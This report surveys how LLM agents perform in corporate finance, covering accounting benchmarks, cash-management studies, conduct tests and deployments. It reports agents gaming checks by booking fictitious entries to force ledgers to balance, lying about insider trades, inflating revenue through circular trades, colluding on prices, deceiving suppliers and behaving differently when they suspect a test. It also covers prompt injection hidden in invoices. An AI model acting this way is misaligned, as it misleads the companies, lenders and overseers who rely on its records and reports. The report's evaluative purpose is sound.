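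A high survival rate can lead a company to delegate too much. The rate doesn't measure how the agent treats lenders, whether it can spot a forged invoice, or what it would do in an economy it has never faced. DeepMind's reviewers draw on experience in safety-critical industries to argue that no set of behavioural tests can by itself justify a high-stakes deployment when nobody can inspect how the system reaches its decisions. Rabanser and colleagues warn against treating good reliability scores as enough reason to deploy an agent.

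Survival rates are more reliable when a company uses them to compare two versions of its own agent in the same simulator. Any flaws in the simulated economy then affect both versions, though they could still favour one. In EnterpriseArena, for example, the written procedure clearly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, even if the survival rates there do not match the risk at a real lender.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from an isolated pilot to real work. A company could add a minimum survival rate for any agent that will help make funding decisions. Only agents that met it would move from the pilot to tests with the company's own records.

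## Tests of bookkeeping, cash management and financial analysis

A treasurer deciding whether to borrow relies on books that show what the company has, spreadsheets that forecast what it will have, and daily choices about which payments can wait. Researchers have tested agents on each of these smaller pieces of work separately. This work is easier to grade than a funding decision, which may take years to prove good or bad.

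### Closing a real company's books

In 2025 the New York research group Penrose built AccountingBench from one year of a real company's financial records. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, the benchmark measured how well the most popular models could close the books. The agent had to close each month itself, starting from the books it had left the month before, whereas in EnterpriseArena closing the books is a single action that the simulator carries out.

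Penrose found that the best models, versions of Claude and Grok from mid-2025, stayed close to a professional accountant's figures for the first few months and then drifted away. Some other models stopped before finishing a single month. When the books did not match the bank balance, agents sometimes passed the check by looking for unrelated transactions that filled the gap.

Suppose an agent records a $10,000 cash sale twice. The books now show $10,000 more cash than the bank does, and an accountant who noticed the difference would look for the cause. If the agent then records a $10,000 expense that never occurred, the cash figures match again, but sales and costs are both $10,000 too high and the accountant no longer has a mismatch to investigate.

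*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in other kinds of long agent tasks. Agents reuse an early mistake in later steps as if it were correct, so their results can be consistent but wrong. As the work gets longer, they tend to patch the latest problem instead of going back to check their assumptions.

### How errors add up over a year

Assume that an agent closes each month correctly with probability 0.95, that the months are independent, and that nobody corrects a mistake once it is in the books. The chance of clean books at the end of the year is

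0.95¹² = 0.54

or 54 per cent. An agent that is right 19 times out of 20 therefore leaves an error in the annual accounts almost half the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of a clean year, it would need to get each month right about 99.6 per cent of the time.

If a reviewer finds and corrects four out of five faulty closes before the next month begins, only 1 per cent of months carry an error into the next, and the chance of a clean year rises to 89 per cent (0.99¹²). A reviewer who checks only the bank balance would miss the January mistake in the example, because the false expense made the books agree with that balance.

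The same arithmetic applies within a single close. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles 20,000 invoice lines with purchase orders. If it handled each line correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, it would make two mistakes on average and finish without any in only about 14 per cent of attempts. One mistake can also cause others, for instance if the agent skips a line and then matches every later adjustment to the wrong record. The final ledger would show only that something had gone wrong.

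Real errors are rarely independent, and they vary in size. An agent that misunderstands how to account for a yearly software licence will probably repeat the mistake every month, while a taxi fare recorded in the wrong category hardly matters. The 54 per cent figure shows how fast a good monthly record can decay, but it is not a forecast for any particular agent.

### Newer tests of the month-end close

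AccountingBench's scores are out of date because the models it tested are well over a year old. A more recent test is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which the AI evaluation company Mercor built with Ramp, a finance software company. It has 160 tasks in ten simulated companies, each frozen at a month-end. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the agent gets a short request with no list of files or suggested method, so it has to find the evidence itself. Professional accountants wrote the tasks and an average of about 14 marking criteria for each.

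Claude Fable 5 did best of the nine models, meeting 56.4 per cent of the criteria in a typical attempt. Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta met 52.6 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.5 per cent. An attempt can meet some of the criteria and still leave the books wrong, for example if a journal entry has the right accounts but the wrong amount.

Complete answers were much rarer. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that nine models each tried every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got the most tasks entirely right at least once, at 21.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol got the most right all eight times, at 2.6 per cent. On 58 per cent of the tasks, none of the 72 attempts was entirely right.

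When agents failed, they had usually found the information they needed but reasoned from it incorrectly. Mercor (2026) classified 74 failures by the three leading models and attributed 53 to faulty reasoning. An agent might spot a discrepancy early on, then omit it from its final journal entry or contradict it. GPT-5.4 likewise set aside its own diagnosis of the lender's cash drain.

Raising the spending limit helped some models more than others. Fable 5 met 11.8 per cent of the criteria with a limit of $1 per task and 56.4 per cent with a limit of $50, when it spent about $32 a run. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four percentage points of that higher score for about $5. Benchek and colleagues found that, under any one limit, models scored lower on the tasks where they spent more, presumably because those tasks were harder. A long, expensive run therefore does not show that the agent has done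 the work well.

Agents do much better when the task is a single entry. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* compared models with outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses, and the models assigned more of them to the right account. Digits sells accounting software, but an independent panel of accountants set the correct answers. DualEntry, another software vendor, tests a wider mix of tasks. ERP News' *AI Still Falls Short of End-to-End Accounting, Despite Benchmark Gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 came first in April 2026 with a score of 79.2 per cent, and that models handled structured tasks well but struggled with multi-step work. When DualEntry published *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), the best model still missed about one task in six.

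### When the documents contradict each other

An agent that makes inconsistent records appear to agree is more dangerous than one that fails to finish. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving six models 710 bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and similar documents. For 480 of the bundles, the model had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, and produce a balance sheet. In the other 230, the documents contradicted each other, for example because an invoice's total did not match its lines, and the model was supposed to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

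GPT-5 did best on the ordinary bundles, producing exactly correct balance sheets for 46 per cent of them. Several other models wrote good entries but added them up wrongly. Only 7 per cent of the balance sheets DeepSeek Chat wrote itself were right, compared with 47 per cent when Tumpati and colleagues ran its entries through ordinary ledger software. A company can avoid most of these addition errors by having ledger software total the entries.

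In a smaller set of tests, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52 per cent of the entries in which it chose the right accounts and amounts, so an auditor following those citations would not find support for the entries. Firmer instructions about citing barely helped.

On the contradictory bundles, the models detected a problem in 80 per cent of attempts. Tumpati and colleagues then tried a harness that compared each balance sheet with the model's own entries, reported any difference, and let the model revise its answer once. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested, but made the models worse at reporting contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified about 12 fewer of the 23 contradictions in this test, and Qwen 3 235B about four fewer. Models told that their totals did not agree tended to rework the numbers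 when they should have reported the contradiction in the documents.

The six models are older than the ones in APEX-Accounting, so newer agents may do this less often. Still, the result suggests that the check would be safer if the harness gave the agent an explicit option to stop and pass the documents to a person when the books don't balance, so that changing the figures is not its only way to finish.

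### Spreadsheets from real offices

*Finch* (2025) uses the untidy files that people exchange at work, whereas the documents in FinBalance are clean and follow set formats. Most of the files come from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 and whose emails later became public. The researchers looked for emails in which staff asked for a change to an attached spreadsheet, and for successive versions of a file that showed what had changed. They turned these and other material into 172 workflows, many of which combine several tasks, such as importing figures, calculating a result and drawing a chart. The average workflow involves eight spreadsheet pages, and the largest has 3.7 million cells.

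Human judges passed 38.4 per cent of GPT-5.1 Pro's workflows and 25 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5.1 Pro completed 48.6 per cent of the workflows with one task, 42.4 per cent of those with two and 33.3 per cent of those with three. It completed one of the 18 workflows with four or more tasks.

This decline is slower at first than the calculation used for the monthly closes would predict. If every task had an independent 48.6 per cent chance of success, an agent would complete only 24 per cent of the two-task workflows and 11 per cent of the three-task ones. Tasks in one workflow share the same files, so an agent that understands them for one task has a better chance with the next. The sharp drop at four tasks may be partly due to the type of work, since most of those workflows required a web search.

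Mistakes in understanding or writing formulas were the most common source of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, at 35 per cent. Data from the wrong place and faulty program code each accounted for 25 per cent, misunderstood tasks for 10 per cent, and bad formatting or charts for 5 per cent. In one pricing sheet, a column's heading suggested a daily figure, but the formula showed that the column represented a payment delay of 55 days. An agent that read only the heading and the values could put cash in a forecast almost two months early.

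Some agents also replaced formulas with fixed numbers. The sheet looks right at first, and human judges sometimes missed the change, but the fixed numbers don't update when someone changes the forecast.

The models in Finch date from late 2025. In October 2026, *MBABench-2.0* (2026) reported that the top agent solved 59 per cent of its harder tasks in building financial spreadsheets. The tasks differ, so the two figures don't measure progress. Misread instructions accounted for 44 per cent of the errors in *MBABench-2.0*. One agent was told that salaries were paid every two weeks but entered a full month's salary each time. Another left out the last of 46 quarterly loan payments. Stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building the spreadsheet, but they misread instructions and made errors of professional judgement as often as weaker ones did.

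### Deciding which payments can wait

Banks send each other large payments through systems that settle each one individually and immediately. A bank's cash manager has to keep enough money ready for urgent payments, but idle money is expensive, and holding payments back delays other banks. A company's treasurer has a similar problem when more bills are due in a day than the account can cover.

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model three such problems. They described each problem in a few sentences, asked the model what it would do, and repeated the question ten times in fresh conversations.

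| Situation | o3's usual choice | Times it chose this |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period | Delay both payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 now, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send only the $1 payment | 9 of 10 |
| $5 to pay now, a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment next, a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period, and a 1.5% cost for cash set aside in advance | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

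Aldasoro and Desai conclude that o3 closely follows prudent cash management practice and that general-purpose models could automate such routine tasks. o3's choices are generally sensible, but the details are less reassuring.

In the problem with payments of $1 and $2, they concede that o3's choice was not the best. After sending $1, the bank has $9 and needs the expected $2 receipt to cover an urgent $10 payment. If it sent the $2 payment instead, it would have $8, and the same receipt would bring it back to exactly $10. The bank would have cleared twice as much at the same risk.

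When o3 set aside $5, it reached a reasonable answer through a bad calculation. It put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045 per cent, on the basis that both expected receipts would have to fail. But the bank needs both receipts to cover the $10 payment, so one failure is enough. The true chance of a shortfall is

0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) = 1.8 per cent

which is 40 times higher. The choice survives because shortfalls in this example are cheap. Another $5 in reserve would cost 7.5 cents, while delaying the $10 payment costs 15 cents plus some interest, and only in 1.8 per cent of cases. If a missed payment could put a company in default on a loan, the same mistake might lead to the wrong decision.

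In the simplest problem, when Aldasoro and Desai lowered the chance of an urgent payment to 0.5 per cent, o3 still delayed both small payments every time. They take this as evidence of caution, but it could equally show that the probability had little effect on o3's decisions. A bank that delayed its ordinary payments every day in case of a one-in-200 event would make almost all of them late, and if many banks did this, payments across the system could stall.

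Ten identical answers show only that the model is fairly consistent, and a model can be consistently wrong. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for ten out of ten is 69 to 100 per cent. Aldasoro and Desai did not ask human cash managers the same questions, so there is no direct comparison with the practice that o3 is supposed to match. Each problem also covers only two or three periods and supplies every relevant fact. A treasurer's agent would have to find the balance, estimate the probabilities from past payments, and make each decision with the cash left after the previous one.

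They also had a ChatGPT agent fill in an online form that presented more such situations. Some involved suspicious requests, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to ask for a human decision in these cases. That is encouraging, but the form listed checking with someone as a possible answer, which a real payment file would not do.

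### Financial analysis

The most recent scores are for analysis of other companies, which finance teams need when they value an acquisition or compare their debts with a competitor's. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests agents on the work of a junior analyst, with questions about public companies' filings. The agent can search the filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. Each question has several marking points, and an answer that gets an essential one wrong receives no credit.

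On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's test with 65.4 per cent. Each question cost $4.38 and took about 16 minutes. Vals AI gives two figures, 51 and 56 per cent, for the share of questions that the best model answered without any mistake. It has since replaced the test with version 2.1.

Scores varied widely by type of question. The best scores were 84.8 per cent for analysing a company's earnings, 81.8 per cent for basic calculations from filings, 52 per cent for comparing valuations across companies and 34.5 per cent for building a financial model. A finance team could reasonably use such an agent to collect and summarise figures that someone will check, but it would have much less reason to rely on a valuation model that the agent had built alone.

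### From task scores to decisions over years

Agents are now dependable enough to do some narrow tasks for a person to check, such as assigning transactions to accounts, extracting figures from filings and summarising results. They still often fail at work with many connected steps, such as a full month-end close, a large linked spreadsheet or a valuation. In the available tests, they are also still weak at reporting contradictions in the records when they could instead make the records agree.

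High scores on Finance Agent v2 went with good results in one business simulation but not in another. The comparison uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. For nine models that also ran the software company in CEO-Bench, the correlation between their Finance Agent v2 scores and the cash in their best run is about 0.7. For the seven models that ran the equipment rental shop in OutfitterBench, it is slightly below zero. GPT-6.1 Sol ran the shop best, but it scored 52 per cent on Finance Agent v2, behind Claude Opus 5.5, MiMo V2.6 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both correlations are imprecise because they cover so few models.

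The contrast with benchmark scores is sharpest in EnterpriseArena. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.9 per cent on Finance Agent v2, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (51 per cent) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (43 per cent). But in Lu and colleagues' plain harness, it was the only one of the three whose lender failed in every run.

One likely reason is that a task test tells the agent what to work on. In month 27, nobody told GPT-5.4 to check its cash balance, and it didn't, although it would have answered correctly if asked about the balance. Task tests also usually start each attempt with fresh records, so an agent's earlier mistakes don't affect later attempts.

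Low task scores are probably a better guide than high ones, because an agent that cannot keep accurate books will plan its borrowing from wrong figures, however good its judgement is otherwise. Grok 4.20 scored 28.5 per cent on Finance Agent v2 and went bankrupt in all three of its CEO-Bench runs. A company could use such tests to exclude weak agents cheaply. It could then run the remaining agents on a copy of its own books for several consecutive months, starting each month from the agent's own closing balances.

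## Tests of conduct: deception, collusion and planted instructions

An agent that forecasts cash flow and keeps books well can still be unsafe with money. It may reach a profit target by misleading a lender or supplier, or obey an instruction that a thief has hidden in an invoice. A survival rate is unlikely to reveal either weakness.

### Pressure to perform

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published an early test of this risk, *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a trader at a struggling simulated investment firm that needed good results, then sent it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been warned that management disapproved of trading on such tips, but it usually bought the shares and then, without being told to lie, gave its manager a false reason for the purchase. Stricter instructions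 against insider trading made the trades less common but did not end them.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but developers now test newer models for honesty under pressure and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When an operator asked it, in standing instructions, to state something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. It was also somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

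Both weaknesses matter in a finance department. An agent might treat it as harmless to falsely tell a supplier that a late payment is on its way. A fraudster can easily claim authorisation by writing "the CFO has approved this".

### A revenue target for two coffee roasters

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would inflate their results to meet a target. The researchers, from the AI company Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, simulated a coffee supply chain of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. An LLM agent ran each firm, which started with $7,000. The firms could sell anything to one another at any agreed price, with up to 90 days to pay.

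In the main test, each of eight models ran one roaster for 90 days while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Sonnet 5.5 also had the highest average net income as the tested roaster, at $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra at $14,369. Five of the eight models beat a fixed rule, which averaged $3,163. Sugiura and colleagues observed no misconduct in these runs, and no tested agent traded with or messaged the rival roaster.

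They then ran 30-day tests in which they gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000, more than any model had reached in that time without a target. In the instructions, the researchers threatened to replace a roaster that missed the target and said that profit, costs and the health of the balance sheet were irrelevant to the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and the researchers varied the model that ran the other.

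When Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival, Astra proposed on the first day that the two firms sell each other their opening stock, 30 kilograms of roasted coffee each, at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, and neither would have to pay until long after the test ended. Auditors call this a circular trade. It would benefit the firms only by raising their reported revenue, and each would owe the other more than four times its starting cash.

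Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused to make a circular trade because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Other models often agreed to such trades. The table gives the number of runs with a circular trade at an inflated price.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net income target | Net income target, with stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
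| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The second and third columns come from tests with a target of $8,000 in net income. A circular trade can inflate income because a firm records a sale when the goods arrive, but records the cost of goods it buys only when it resells them. In one run, two Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. One agent's kilogram had cost $7, so that agent recorded a profit of $11,993. The kilogram it received in return stayed on its books as stock worth $12,000.

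The trade also led the rival roaster to turn down real orders from both retailers, because filling them would have meant roasting the $12,000 kilogram first.

In the last column, the simulator wrote stock down to recent market prices at the end of the run, which removed most of the gain. The two Astra agents then influenced the market price by ceasing to sell specialty coffee to retailers late in the run and selling it to each other at the highest price the valuation rule allowed.

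A single added sentence stopped the inflated trades. Sugiura and colleagues tested two versions, one warning that an outside auditor would review every transaction and the other stating that such trades were fraud. With two Astra agents and the revenue target, no inflated trades occurred in three runs of each version. If the sentences had made no difference, the chance that the three runs with inflated trades would be exactly the three without an added sentence would have been 1 in 84.

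In the honest runs, the first roaster's average revenue halved to about $17,300, which was below the target. It lost $2,065 with the audit warning and $3,896 with the ban on fraud, because the agents were selling coffee below cost to raise revenue. An agent with a poorly chosen target can therefore lose a company money even if it breaks no rules.

Three runs per pairing can show that a model sometimes does this, but not how often. Even when all three runs show the behaviour, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is 29 to 100 per cent. Real accounting standards might also bar the firms from counting such sales as revenue, although an auditor would have to detect the sales first.

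The two highest earners behaved in opposite ways, so ability did not predict conduct in this test. Whether the trades happened depended on the other firm's agent, and when two copies of Astra were paired, they agreed to a trade in every run with the revenue target. A company can't count on its trading partners to refuse an improper deal, especially if they use the same model.

### Price-fixing and false quotes among vending machines

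In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs has several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine without rivals, a figure that Vending Times mistakenly gave as its balance in this contest.

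GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 also proposed or joined price-fixing schemes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements, including price floors and a division of products between the machines. It invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

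Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. The two results could both be accurate, because a developer's average covers many kinds of conversation, while the vending agents spend a year bargaining for profit. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers or banks would learn more from a negotiation test than from a general honesty score.

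Newer models have improved on price collusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a contest among three models in which only Fable 5 started price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, by September, none of these three models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

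GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games in that round. The score is the final bank balance, so unpaid goods count as a gain. In a real company, the unpaid bill would be an unrecorded debt, and the supplier would probably ask for the money eventually.

### Instructions hidden in invoices and messages

Prompt injection is text planted in a document or message that an agent mistakes for an instruction. Finance agents are exposed to it because much of their work starts with an invoice, email or notice from outside the company.

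AgentDojo, a test of resistance to these attacks, includes a set of banking tasks, which *AutoDojo* (2026) lists. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file. In another, the agent must read a landlord's notices and change the rent payment to match. Six of the first nine tasks leave out a detail, such as the amount, that the agent has to find. The agent can't ignore what outsiders write, because it needs their figures to do the job.

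The security company Gray Swan runs a broader benchmark, built with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and other partners. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The attackers try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

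| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic, succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2 per cent of cases. For most others, the figure was 24 to 53 per cent. The test conditions differed somewhat, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard filters, which sent 23 per cent of Fable 5.1's work to an older model, while the others ran on public services that may have had their own safeguards.

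Attackers' success also depended on how the agent operated other software. They succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1 per cent of cases when Fable 5.1 worked through screens as a person would, but in none when it used software tools directly. An agent that clicks through a bank's website may therefore be at greater risk than one that sends payments through a dedicated tool.

Even a very low success rate can be a problem, because an attacker can send the same message to many companies at almost no cost. If each of 1,000 hostile documents independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

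The risk could be higher than measured for a company that a thief specifically targets. Anthropic reported results only for models that the competitors had not attacked, because models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them. A thief who can practise on the model a company uses may be able to tailor attacks to it too.

An agent that resists planted instructions can still pay a fraudulent invoice. A forged invoice with the thief's account number may contain no planted instruction, and an agent that pays it has done what its user asked. Only checking the account number against the supplier's known details would catch the fraud.

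Tests of payment decisions are still limited. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) uses small budgets and simulated sellers, and reports one scored run for each configuration and task. Its developer, BlockRun, also operates the service used to run the tested models.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. Other models may suspect a test without disclosing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. A finance team that searched that model's messages for signs of suspicion would have missed most cases.

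Anthropic has therefore also examined models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses its results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audited conversations, the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

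A simple formula shows why that matters:

misconduct rate in the test = a × t + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of test cases in which the agent suspects a test, t is its misconduct rate in those cases, and r is its misconduct rate when it believes the situation is real. Suppose a is 80 per cent. An agent that never cheats when it suspects a test, but cheats 20 per cent of the time otherwise, would cheat in 4 per cent of test cases. If it never suspected a test in real use, it would cheat there 20 per cent of the time, five times the test rate. Under the same assumption, an agent that cheats 20 per cent of the time when it suspects a test, and never otherwise, would cheat in 16 per cent of test cases but never in real use.

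Anthropic and AISI both investigated Claude Mythos 5 after it targeted a real software developer during a security test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that it was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

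A model's suspicion can also distort a test of its business ability. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 ran a vending machine for a simulated year. The model recalled details from the benchmark's paper and mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and ranked 12th. Its suspicion of everyone it dealt with may partly explain the low rank, but it was reasonable to be suspicious because the simulation does include suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt.

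### Whether artificial scenarios exaggerate misconduct

The scenarios may also have caused some of the misconduct in these tests. The roasters in CoffeeBench were told to care only about revenue and could choose any method. GPT-6 Astra may have seen the circular trade as a legal move in a game. It openly proposed the version that inflated income, calling it a "transparent reciprocal purchase", and explained the scoring rule that made it work. One sentence about auditors or fraud changed its behaviour, and most real companies would have such a rule.

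But pressure to meet targets is a common cause of accounting fraud by people, so a finance agent may well receive similar instructions at work. There is also evidence against excusing misconduct on the grounds that the agent thought nobody real was involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated AISI's security test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

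Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results for other developers' models. They recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence of a problem even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, an agent that has deceived simulated suppliers shouldn't negotiate with real ones unsupervised.

A company could measure how its agent's behavior changes when it suspects a test by running the same cases in two forms. One would use invented firms and an obvious test setting. The other would use copies of the company's own invoices, supplier names and correspondence, with no connection to the bank. If the agent behaved much better in the first form, its good conduct in published tests would be a poor guide to how it would treat the company's real suppliers.

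## What deployments, incidents and surveys show

Companies that use LLM agents in finance have published little of the real-world evidence that simulations lack. Those that describe their agents publicly mostly use them to prepare work for people to check. Agents that spend real money with little supervision mostly run small experimental businesses, most of which have lost money.

### Inside OpenAI's finance department

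In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its own finance department as "customer zero" for the agents it is developing with PwC. The announcement mixes work the department already does with plans, and the table separates the two. Neither company gives delegation levels, so the last column shows the levels their descriptions suggest.

| Work | Status in May 2026 | Likely delegation level |
|---|---|---|
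| Processing contracts with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Running | Prepare |
| Managing more than 200 investor interactions during a fundraising, with a tool called IR-GPT | Running | Prepare |
| Supporting treasury, tax and reporting with tools such as ChatGPT and Codex | Running, no results given | Advise or prepare |
| A procurement agent | Being built | Prepare, with some direct changes to records |
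| Monitoring payments, updating forecasts, checking invoices against policy | Work that agents "can help" with | Advise |

News coverage has blurred these differences. Crosdale reported that OpenAI's finance department already used its tools to monitor payments and update forecasts, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI to Test Agentic AI Finance Tools In-House With PwC’s Help* described the project as a planned test.

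The only productivity figure comes from OpenAI, which reports that Codex lets a team of the same size process five times as many contracts. If the team spends the same total hours on contracts, each contract gets a fifth of the staff time it did before. Whether that is safe depends on how many bad terms the agent misses, and OpenAI gives no error rate.

According to PwC (2026), procurement agents will create requisitions (internal requests to buy something) and record deliveries, among other tasks. If software pays any invoice that matches an order and a delivery record, an agent that created both could trigger payment for goods that never arrived. PwC says people will supervise the agents and remain accountable for the results, but doesn't specify whether a person must confirm each delivery.

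Anthropic says PwC is also launching a finance business group that will use Claude. It adds that Claude is already in production in professional sports operations, but that use has little relevance to a treasurer's work.

In October 2026, *The $100 Million CFO's Playbook for Onboarding AI Agents*, from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, described agents as moving from processing transactions to executing them. But in May of that year, neither OpenAI nor PwC had described an agent that releases payments by itself.

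### Accountants who used AI

The most detailed field evidence comes from bookkeeping software that suggests entries to an accountant. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, the software can classify transactions, summarise contracts and detect anomalies, and it gives each recommendation a confidence score.

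Choi and Xie found that weekly client support was 55 per cent higher among accountants who used the AI. These accountants also moved about 8.5 per cent of their time, or about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week, from data entry to work such as checking quality and talking to clients.

They finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner, in about two weeks. The earlier close could matter more for liquidity than the time saved, because it gives a treasurer an extra week to react to a growing shortfall.

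Choi and Xie also say that financial reporting improved. Part of their evidence is a 12 per cent rise in the detail of the general ledger, the company's main record of transactions. A more detailed ledger might split payroll into separate accounts for wages, bonuses and benefits. This makes the records easier to analyse, but it doesn't show that the entries are correct, and having more accounts gives software more ways to misclassify a transaction.

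A bigger problem is that the firms chose whether to use AI. Well-run firms may both adopt new software sooner and close their books faster, in which case the effect of good management would be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Choi and Xie acknowledged this when they registered the study as *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024). They planned an experiment that would randomly assign 50 accountants to use the AI and 50 to work without it. Their paper reports only preliminary results from a pilot.

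In *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, Murray (2025) reports that senior accountants also gained more from the software than junior staff did. Senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its suggestions even when it had marked them as uncertain. A company that introduces such software to manage with fewer experienced accountants may therefore benefit less than the averages suggest.

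### A shop with real customers

*Project Vend* gave an agent much more freedom. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with real customers through Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs employees stocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler.

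The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without researching their cost, and the shop's net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large number of them to sell at a loss. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. An employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius then announced it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

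For a finance team, its most worrying mistake was giving customers details of a payment account it had made up. The same error in a supplier's bank details could send a company's money to a stranger.

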